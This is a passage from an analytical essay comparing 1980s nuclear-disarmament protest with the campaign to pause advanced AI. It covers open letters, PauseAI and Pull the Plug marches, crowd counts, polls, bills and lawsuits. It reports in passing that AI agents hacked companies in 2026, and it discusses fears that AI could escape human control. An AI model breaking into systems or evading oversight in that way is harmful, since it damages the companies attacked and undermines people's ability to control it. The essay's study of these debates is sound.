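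Lakenheath is harder to explain this way, since it is a real base with a fence. Campaigners have camped outside it but have drawn only hundreds of people, compared with the 30,000 who surrounded Greenham in December 1982. Secrecy probably explains some of the difference. The British government will neither confirm nor deny that the bombs are there, so opponents have had no announcement or delivery date to organise around. The bombs would also stay in vaults on a base that Americans have used for decades, whereas cruise missile convoys drove through villages at night. An *i* newspaper report, quoted in nuclear-news' *Inside the Suffolk village next to a US airbase with nuclear weapons* (2026), found local people "surprisingly unperturbed" that November, though it was mainly about a security alert connected with the war in Iran.

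Many Europeans also blame Russia, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the movement of the 1980s took off just after the Soviet Union had deployed the SS-20 and invaded Afghanistan. Ukraine, however, borders NATO countries, and in the 1990s it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in return for assurances that Russia later broke. Although Ukraine never had full control of those weapons, its example makes unilateral disarmament much harder to argue for. Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War, joined it in 2023 and 2024.

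People were still willing to march. CND helped to organise the February 2003 demonstration against the Iraq War, one of the largest in British history, and tens of thousands marched in London in 2016 against replacing the Trident submarines. In September 2019, weeks after the INF Treaty ended, several million people worldwide joined strikes and marches about climate change. Johnson wrote in 2023 that she worried about the climate as much as about nuclear weapons.

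The surviving organisations had also learned to work without mass protests. ICAN won its treaty mainly through diplomats, lawyers and survivors' testimony. This approach suited the UN but did little to build a following in the nuclear states. In December 2026 Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, called for the five main nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces. His proposal resembles Randall Forsberg's from 1980, but no campaign of comparable size supports it.

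## Has a comparable public movement formed around advanced AI?

Campaigners have been building a movement against the unchecked development of advanced AI since 2023, but as of late 2026 their marches still attract only hundreds of people. Their best-known demand is a pause in developing more capable systems until somebody can show that those systems are safe. Polls suggest that most Americans are sympathetic, and a few members of Congress support the idea, but no government has adopted it.

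### From open letters to marches

The campaign over advanced AI, like Russell's in 1955, began with eminent people signing statements. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't ask them to do anything specific, which probably made it easier to sign.

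The institute went further in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama.

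Street protest over AI started on a much smaller scale. The international group PauseAI began in 2023. Its British director, Joseph Miller, recalls in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that only two people came to its first protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office.

The movement grew suddenly in September 2026. News of AI agents hacking companies had already alarmed the public when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the pace of improvement in AI had to slow. Within about a fortnight, according to Foot, tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI's British campaign. PauseAI also held a rally in Berlin, one of the first of its kind in Germany. The Walsroder Zeitung headlined its report *Warum die Sorge vor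 KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026), or "Why worry about AI drives only a few people onto the streets".

### What the campaigners fear

PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race mainly fear that people will lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who once hoped to find a way to extend human life. She now thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years, and cries about it a few times a week. She has interrupted her degree to write about AI safety and volunteer for PauseAI. She is not against technology and thinks AI could do a lot of good if governments made it safe first.

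PauseAI's British branch wants an international treaty that would temporarily stop the training of the most advanced models. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

Pull The Plug, a British group, objects more to what AI companies are already doing. Its page *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, the use of copyrighted work to train models, pressure on public services and damage to the environment. Its *About Us* page says the group is neither "against tech" nor "anti-AI". It wants the government to pay for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and then make binding decisions about AI.

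In the United States, climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions founded Irreplaceable in August 2026. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* warns that AI could kill everyone and also objects to lost jobs, stolen work, surveillance and harm to the climate. The word "freeze" is a deliberate reference to the American nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s.

Local campaigns usually have the narrower aim of stopping a particular data centre. Residents of Great Torrington, a small town in Devon, are fighting a plan for a huge one nearby. After a severe drought, a farmer on the local council worries about how much water it would use, though the developer promises a closed cooling system that would not drain local supplies. In east London, campaigners oppose a data centre on an old brewery site in Brick Lane because the area badly needs housing.

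Some activists hold several of these fears at once. Anadolu Ajansı's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi* describes how a member of Pull the Plug interrupted a panel discussion in London in September. She said that people were frightened by a 10 per cent chance that AI would destroy everyone within ten years, and by data centres that could push two-thirds of the country into drought. The 10 per cent figure resembles a personal estimate that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had posted that month, though nobody has a reliable way to calculate such a number.

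### How many people came?

In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against superintelligence. One of them, Michael Trazzi, fasted outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week. He had been to a small, brief PauseAI protest and thought it put no pressure on anyone. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes him as saying that protesters have to come back every day, "actually being annoying". A hunger strike suits a movement with few members because one person can attract reporters.

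The marches and rallies of 2026 were larger, but not by much:

| Date in 2026 | Protest | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London, past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta | About 300 |
| July | San Francisco, at the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Hundreds |
| 17 September | San Francisco, outside a technology conference | About two dozen |
| 20 October | Walkout in about 50 American cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI's San Francisco office |
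| 21 November | London, from the BBC to Downing Street | Hundreds, perhaps close to 1,000 |
| 5 December | London, from the BBC to Downing Street | Hundreds |

The San Francisco figures come from local reporters: Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, for July; Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, for September; and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) for October. The October walkout, Irreplaceable's first big event, drew two dozen people in San Francisco. If all 50 places had matched that, about 1,200 people would have taken part nationwide. Some places may have done much better, but two dozen is a poor turnout in the city where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

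PauseAI (2026) put attendance at the London march in February at "more than 300" and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* also estimated 300 at the peak. Yet a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered marching with "thousands". People in a crowd are bad at judging its size, and organisers have a reason to exaggerate. Full Fact's *How accurate are crowd counts at large events?* cites a 2023 pro-Palestinian march in London, which the organisers put at 800,000 people and the police at 300,000.

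Reports disagree about the size of PauseAI's march on 21 November. The best report, Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, is by a named reporter in London and gives "hundreds". *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, gives nearly 1,000 without saying who counted them. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) also gives about 1,000, a figure that probably came from PauseAI. All three can be roughly right if the crowd was between 500 and 1,000. PauseAI's February figure matched an outside estimate, so its November figure deserves some trust too.

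Pull the Plug organised the march of 5 December with more than 30 other organisations, including Amnesty International UK, Black Lives Matter UK and Extinction Rebellion. LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026) reports that hundreds of people came and that the organisers called it one of the biggest demonstrations ever held against AI. If fewer than 1,000 people came, each organisation brought about 30 on average. The campaign in Devon brought 35 by coach. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026), a report in the newspaper Socialist Worker, says that according to one of them, hundreds had attended public meetings at home about the data centre. A planning dispute in a small town may therefore have drawn about as many people as a national march.

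### Should the movement try to be broad?

People who worry about losing control of AI have usually preferred to work inside laboratories, think tanks and government. Transformer credits this approach with parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the British government's AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump has since cancelled Biden's order, and the EU has postponed some of its rules. Officials who agree with safety researchers can lose their jobs at the next election, which is a good argument for winning over voters too.

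The harder question is whether to join forces with everyone else who dislikes AI. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, thinks a mass movement would adopt simplistic slogans and push for misguided policies. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, expects that passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem would take over. He cites the water use of data centres as one issue the two sides cannot agree on.

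Cathy Rogers, who studies protest at the research group Social Change Lab, thinks specialists underestimate the public. She notes that very different groups in the climate movement share the aim of limiting warming, but she isn't sure people worried about AI could find a similar common aim. Screenwriters want to be paid for their work, and Devon farmers want their water. Neither group needs a worldwide pause in AI development, and a pause might not help them much, because companies could keep using their existing models and data centres.

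Leicht and Nguyen are probably right that a broad movement would make some bad arguments. But many supporters of the nuclear freeze couldn't have explained how to verify it, and they still persuaded politicians to take arms control more seriously. A greater danger may be that AI becomes a partisan issue. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says that this happened to climate change in America and that his group must avoid it "at all costs". Nearly all of Irreplaceable's partners belong to the American left, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement, Women's March and Public Citizen. The 2025 statement on superintelligence, which both Bannon and Rice signed, was more politically balanced than the walkout.

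### A threat at OpenAI

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI publicly condemned violence. PauseAI also forbids its members to break the law, which sets it apart from groups that block doors and from the disarmament campaigners who went to prison.

Researchers call the more confrontational part of a movement its "radical flank". Rogers says it can help moderates by drawing attention to the cause, or damage the whole movement if people turn violent. Her group studied Insulate Britain, whose members sat down on major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactic, but home insulation became a much more prominent issue, which moderate groups were able to use.

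This is a reasonable case for peaceful disruption, but it doesn't extend to threats. A threat goes beyond the inconvenience of a sit-down in the road because it frightens the employees campaigners most need to persuade. Some of the movement's most effective witnesses, such as Coxon, have come from inside the companies. Small groups with few rules also find it hard to stop somebody from acting in their name. The women at Greenham could at least argue about bolt cutters in person, but many of today's supporters know each other only online.

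The recent marches seem to have been orderly. Mills says that the police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon on 5 December.

### Polls and the 2026 elections

Polls have found wide support for slowing AI down. A 2025 Gallup survey found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. In a Future of Life Institute survey that autumn, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or should never be built, while 5 per cent wanted fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, so it had an interest in the result, but Gallup had none and found even more support for a milder proposition. Transformer reports that 72 per cent of people surveyed in Britain by the Ada Lovelace Institute said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent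 in 2023.

About as many Americans supported the nuclear freeze in 1983 as support slowing AI, so public opinion does not explain most of the gap between the two movements. People can approve of slowing AI without caring enough to march or change their vote. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has also said that those who understand the issue best "tend to not like protesting".

The November 2026 midterms were a better test of how much voters cared. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on jobs lost to AI, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These are mostly the concerns of Irreplaceable and the local campaigns rather than PauseAI. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races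 and ballot measures.

Both sides had money. In August 2025 investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a network of campaign groups called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It promised to support candidates who favoured the industry and oppose those who did not. Transformer's analysis found that the industry's groups did poorly in the midterms and that groups supporting AI safety did well. Part of this may have been luck. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so a group that had backed many Democrats would look successful whatever voters thought about AI. Even so, members of Congress have learned that they can annoy the AI industry and still win.

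### Congress, Parliament and the courts

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. It is the closest thing in Congress to what the marchers want. Three other proposals are more modest, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require official approval before a company released an advanced model. Another, the draft SAFE AI Act, has one Republican supporter and would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. None of these bills has become law, and President Trump would have to sign any that passed.

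British campaigners have concentrated on Parliament. PauseAI's British branch proposed the AI safety debate that MPs held in December 2025, according to its own review, *One year of PauseAI UK*. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that by September 2026 more than 70 parliamentarians were pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence. On 30 November, nine days after PauseAI marched to Downing Street, Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He did not call for a pause, and he indicated that a British law would have to wait for international principles. The parliamentarians probably influenced him more than the march, and the year's hacking incidents may have mattered more than either.

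On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, one of Irreplaceable's partners, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that month that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. The Greenham women lost their case against Reagan because the judge thought courts could not decide whether missiles made war more likely. The non-profits are using a more ordinary kind of law and suing companies instead of a president. But a judge would still have to decide how dangerous future AI systems will be, and may be just as reluctant.

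### Size, breadth, organisation and results

The AI movement is tiny by the standards of the 1980s. Irreplaceable reminds its supporters of the June 1982 march to Central Park, which drew at least 750,000 people, 750 times the highest attendance figure for the London march of 21 November.

PauseAI's supporters hope to catch up through steady growth. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a scenario in which protests double in size every seven months until a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a global pause. Growing from 300 people to a million takes about 11.7 doublings, so the march would happen around the end of 2032. The same curve predicts about 710 people for 21 November 2026, which fits the reports well. But two marches are very little evidence for a trend, and protest movements tend to grow in bursts after alarming events. The scenario is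 also slow for people who, like Rehman, think humanity may have only two years.

The movement does much better on breadth. Nurses, artists, climate activists, students, farmers and AI researchers have all joined in some form. So many employees have resigned from AI laboratories and called for a halt that campaigners can fill a web page with their warnings, and the nuclear movement had no equivalent from weapons laboratories. But these people have not settled on one demand. The American groups came closest in October, when they all marched for a freeze.

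The organisations are young and mostly small. Pull the Plug's website lists a team of five, whereas CND had 40 full-time staff in 1985. PauseAI's tens of thousands of new supporters could change this, but signing up online takes a minute, and only a small fraction of them came to the march in November. The movement has no counterpart to the Dutch churches, which could put pressure on a governing party from within. Trade unions might eventually apply similar pressure if enough of their members lose jobs to AI.

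The movement has so far won nothing on its central demand. It has helped make strong regulation respectable in Washington and London, though much of that change came from AI companies' own accidents and warnings. Local campaigns have won the clearest victories. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks such disputes, estimated in 2025 that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of American data centres in two years, with delayed projects making up most of the total. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents objected to its use of water and electricity, but the developer then tried to build it just outside the city.

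## How far does the nuclear comparison hold for AI?

Campaigners against nuclear weapons and against advanced AI have made similar demands and heard the same reply, that a rival would carry on regardless. But most of the differences between the two cases make the AI campaigners' task harder. Private companies build AI for profit, many people like using it, and nobody has seen the catastrophe the campaigners fear. A halt to AI development would also be harder to verify than a ban on missiles. However, AI companies depend on customers, planning permission and scarce employees, which exposes them to kinds of pressure the Pentagon never faced.

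### Who builds it, and who profits

In February 2026 more than 60 specialists in nuclear weapons and AI met in Washington to compare the two technologies. Edward Markey, who had introduced the freeze resolution in the House in 1982 and is now a senator, addressed them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on the meeting, puts the cost of the wartime bomb project at less than $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion. The government paid for the bomb, while companies are paying for most of the data centres and expect a profit. (The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, helped to fund the meeting.)

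A president could cut missile production by buying fewer missiles, because the manufacturers had hardly any other customers. No government can stop AI development that way, so it would have to restrain rich companies by law, against the wishes of many people who earn a living from them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) imagines AI companies' employees and suppliers forming an "AI-loyalist" bloc with its own political power.

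Private ownership also gives campaigners some opportunities. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) attributes such successes to the shortage of skilled researchers, whom companies cannot easily replace. But a pause would be a larger concession than giving up one contract, because AI companies would have to stop improving their main product.

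### Use, harm and places

People had no everyday use for Pershing missiles, so they lost nothing when the missiles were removed, but they do use AI. In *Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence, 2025), the research group Social Change Lab judged that people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it". Opinion has probably soured since. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026) cites a poll in which American voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. A pause would also let people keep the AI they already use. They would give up only future improvements, which are easier to forgo, though this could change if someone credibly promised a cure for cancer.

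The lack of a visible catastrophe is a bigger handicap. People in the 1950s knew what a bomb had done to Hiroshima, and parents could read how much strontium-90 was in their children's teeth. Defenders of nuclear weapons said deterrence would prevent a war, but they did not deny that a war would be terrible. In the AI debate, people disagree about whether a catastrophe is even possible. AI has already caused smaller harms, such as wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition, but these do not show that a future system could escape human control.

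AI campaigners also have no equivalent of Greenham Common. The cruise missiles had a known base and arrival date. An AI model can reach users everywhere from distant data centres, and companies can release a new one with little warning. Protesters can surround an office or a data centre, but the work can move elsewhere. Local opponents can, however, get a data centre refused by their city council, as happened in Tucson in 2025, whereas Newbury's council had no power to refuse the missiles.

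### Could rivals check a halt?

The hardest part of a nuclear freeze to verify was the halt to production, because production happened inside factories. A pause in AI development would have the same problem, because the banned work would happen inside buildings that also have permitted uses. From above, a data centre looks much the same whether it is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

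Inspectors could start with specialised AI chips, since very few companies can make the most advanced ones. But they would also need to know what the chips were doing, and finding out might reveal a company's most valuable secrets. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch a missile being cut up or blown up to confirm that it had been destroyed, but a government that deletes an AI model may have kept a copy.

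Participants at the Washington meeting doubted that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, was a suitable model for AI. The Federation of American Scientists suggests building norms and confidence in small steps instead. That is sensible, but inspection also looked hopeless for most of the Cold War, until the Soviet Union let the American seismometers into Kazakhstan. It helped that seismologists had spent nearly thirty years improving their methods. Research on how to verify an AI pause could be similarly useful long before any government wants one.

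### How much time is there?

The nuclear movement failed to stop the missiles from arriving in 1983, but it could recover from that defeat because nobody fired them, and they were gone by 1991. Campaigners who expect AI to escape human control think they would get no second chance. This urgency can help them recruit, but it leaves little time to build an organisation. Joseph Miller of PauseAI takes heart from the British abolitionists, but as Transformer points out, they needed twenty years to end the slave trade after founding their committee in 1787, and about thirty more to end slavery.

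### Putting a number on protest

Charlie Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, tried to estimate how much protest had helped to restrain other technologies. He was answering Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had argued that general-purpose technologies such as electricity always spread eventually. Harrison thought electricity was the wrong comparison because individual inventors had developed it, while a few rich companies are building AI during a contest between America and China. He looked instead for technologies with commercial or strategic forces behind them, and reasons for restraint, similar to those for AI.

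He spent two to four hours on each case. For each outcome, he defined the influence of protest as the probability of the outcome with the protests minus its probability without them. These are some of his estimates:

| Outcome | Influence of protest |
|---|---|
| Reagan's move towards a "nuclear freeze" | 20–40% |
| The arms treaties that followed | 5–15% |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15% |
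| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power | 10–30% |
| Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s | 30–50% |
| Specific British emissions cuts in 2019 | 40–70% |

Suppose the INF Treaty had a 40 per cent chance with the protests and 30 per cent without them. The protests' influence would then be 10 percentage points, which is the middle of Harrison's range for the treaties.

The 10-point difference does not mean that protest deserves 10 per cent of the credit for the treaty, nor does it show how likely it is that the signed treaty depended on protest. In this example that probability is 10 in 40, or a quarter, assuming that protest never prevented a treaty. If the chances had been 95 per cent with protest and 85 per cent without it, the difference would still be 10 points, but the probability would be only 10 in 95, or about 11 per cent. Harrison gives only the difference,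 so readers cannot work out which situation he has in mind.

A more basic problem with the estimate for Reagan is that people cannot agree on how to describe the outcome, which makes it hard to give it a probability. Reagan became readier to negotiate but never accepted a freeze. Part of Harrison's evidence is Reagan's remark to Shultz about going to see Andropov, but nothing came of the idea. In *Froze and reversed the arms race* (2026), a post on his blog Politics Outdoors, the political scientist David Meyer says the outcome was "both less and more than what most activists imagined possible".

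Harrison's figure for the treaties may be too low for protest as a whole, because he considered only the American campaign and the zero option owed more to protest in Western Europe. What he calls confidence intervals are personal judgements made after a few hours' reading, not ranges calculated from data. He is open about this, and about having joined AI protests. Knopf's research on American arms talks is much better evidence that protest can bring a government to negotiate.

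Harrison also chose cases in which protest might have worked, so they cannot show how often protest works, but they are more useful for showing what helped. For example, the chemical company DuPont came to support limits on CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, partly because it could sell the substitutes. Harrison saw no comparable substitute for the most advanced AI.

One of Harrison's readers also objected that none of the industries in his study could have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, as AI companies might. Harrison had thought that AI lobbying was still fairly small, and noted that biotechnology firms spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. By April 2026, Leading the Future, the AI industry's network of campaign groups, claimed to have raised $140 million by itself, according to Transformer. Harrison's view that AI lobbying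 is fairly small is therefore out of date, although the industry's groups did poorly in that November's elections, which suggests that money does not decide the outcome by itself.

### Scientists who warn

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the closest equivalents to the scientists who signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. They helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work. They have more technical authority on AI than Russell, a philosopher, had on nuclear bombs. The Manifesto's gathering of laureates also has a modern counterpart in the assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome, which Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association addressed in July 2026 (Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*).

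Scientists and other advocates worried about AI also reached a head of government quickly. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, credits their repeated meetings with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, for the government's AI safety institute and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The Manifesto's organisers needed two years to hold the first Pugwash conference. But Sunak lost office in 2024, and in 2025 Leicht argued that this approach was finished. Gorbachev, who did not have to win an election, was a more secure patron for Evgeny Velikhov and his colleagues.

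AI scientists are less united than the nuclear scientists were. Belfield draws on research showing that groups of experts are best at persuading governments when the issue is uncertain and prominent, and when they have access to decision-makers and get involved early. They also do better if they have respected data and are more credible and united than their opponents. In 2020 Belfield thought that AI researchers met most of these conditions but was unsure whether they would stay united. Jedlička now finds that the views of the best-known researchers range from deep pessimism to great optimism, and names Hinton, Bengio, Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun.

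The nuclear scientists Edward Teller and Linus Pauling disagreed about almost everything to do with testing, but they agreed that hydrogen bombs worked. Leading AI scientists disagree about whether the threat is real. Hinton says that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio, dismisses the idea, so a politician who would rather do nothing can choose to believe LeCun.

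Money also makes the AI warnings harder to judge. None of the Manifesto's eleven signatories worked for a weapons laboratory in 1955. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Bengio is a professor, but many others who warn about AI work or have worked for the companies building it. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they feared what AI might do. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, compared this to finding that people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies: "you might think that something was going wrong" (quoted in Transformer).

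Those ties give the scientists power as well as a conflict of interest. Pauling could collect signatures, but he could not slow a weapons programme by resigning from it. AI researchers can threaten to leave or refuse to work with an institution. In 2018, 50 of them announced a boycott of a South Korean university over its work with an arms company, and the university soon promised not to develop autonomous weapons. This power depends on researchers being scarce, so it will shrink if AI systems take over more of the research.

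### For and against a mass movement

Social Change Lab thinks that AI campaigners have relied too much on experts. *AI is on the march*, a report for the group by Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), describes most advocacy so far as "disconnected from broader public energy" (quoted in Transformer) and calls for more coordination and for funding that supports local organisers. Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI's American branch, agrees, saying that a pause is already popular and that the group's job is to turn that popularity into action.

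Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) makes the fullest case against this. He argues that a movement needs a stable demand, but useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement founded on banning models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, for instance, would already be stuck with an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits and check the number of deaths, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Leicht expects that people with more tangible complaints would take over such a movement.

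Leicht also fears that organisers would discredit the support that already exists. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. He thinks the opposition impressed senators because it looked spontaneous, and would have impressed them less if wealthy donors had visibly organised it. He would rather see separate groups with narrow interests, such as young people, artists or workers. In a later reply to a reader, he said he had no objection to democratic engagement, only to building a movement strategically.

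The freeze campaign partly supports his worry about losing control of a demand, since Congress filled the resolution with exceptions after politicians adopted it. But the demand itself had stayed the same since 1980. The AI demand to "stop until you can show it is safe" could be just as durable, even if the technical rules behind it keep changing. His point about donors is weaker. Opponents accused CND and the freeze campaign of being Soviet fronts although both had huge numbers of genuine supporters, so AI campaigners can expect similar charges however they organise. Having many real members is probably the best answer to those charges.

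Leicht's warning about extremists looked stronger after 10 April 2026, when somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack, but the messages still gave journalists a reason to name the group. Transformer draws the opposite lesson, that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence, and one attack is too little evidence to tell which effect is larger.

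The two sides also disagree about which fears to put first. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that protests about jobs, surveillance and data centres will draw crowds, and that warnings about extinction need the support of such causes to be heard. In one survey, extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites another, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. It also notes that three people at the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction argument to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians. The best message may therefore depend on the audience.

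The test ban shows that a campaign about present-day harm can reduce that harm without stopping the development that causes it. After the 1963 treaty dealt with most of the fallout, the movement collapsed, while weapons development continued through underground tests. An AI movement built on concerns about jobs and data centres could win retraining schemes and cleaner power stations while companies kept building more capable systems. McCoy is probably right that such a movement would be larger, but its leaders would need to tie the popular demands to a limit on development from the start.

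### Waiting for a shock

Waging Nonviolence argues that shocking events mostly strengthen movements that already exist, as Chernobyl did for the campaign against nuclear power. If so, AI campaigners should build their organisations before a disaster. The history of nuclear protest only partly supports this. The Tokyo housewives of 1954 had no national campaign to join, and Suleimenov's movement in Kazakhstan began only after the gas leak of 1989. CND existed in 1979, but many local groups formed without its help. An organisation seems less necessary for starting protests than for keeping people involved afterwards.

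The shock need not be a catastrophe either. Harrison found that opposition to genetically modified crops in Europe rose sharply after the outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved the crops.

The hacking of companies by AI agents in 2026 had some of the effects campaigners expect from such an event. PauseAI already existed, so it could take in the surge of British supporters that September. But Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to slow down came in the same month, so it is impossible to say how much of the surge the hacking caused. Few of the new supporters marched in November. The agents had broken into computer systems, which most people never see, whereas fallout from the Bravo test had got into people's food.

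It is too early to say that the incidents failed to start a mass movement. The first huge European marches against the new missiles took place in October 1981, 22 months after NATO's decision. At the same pace, huge marches about AI would begin around July 2028.
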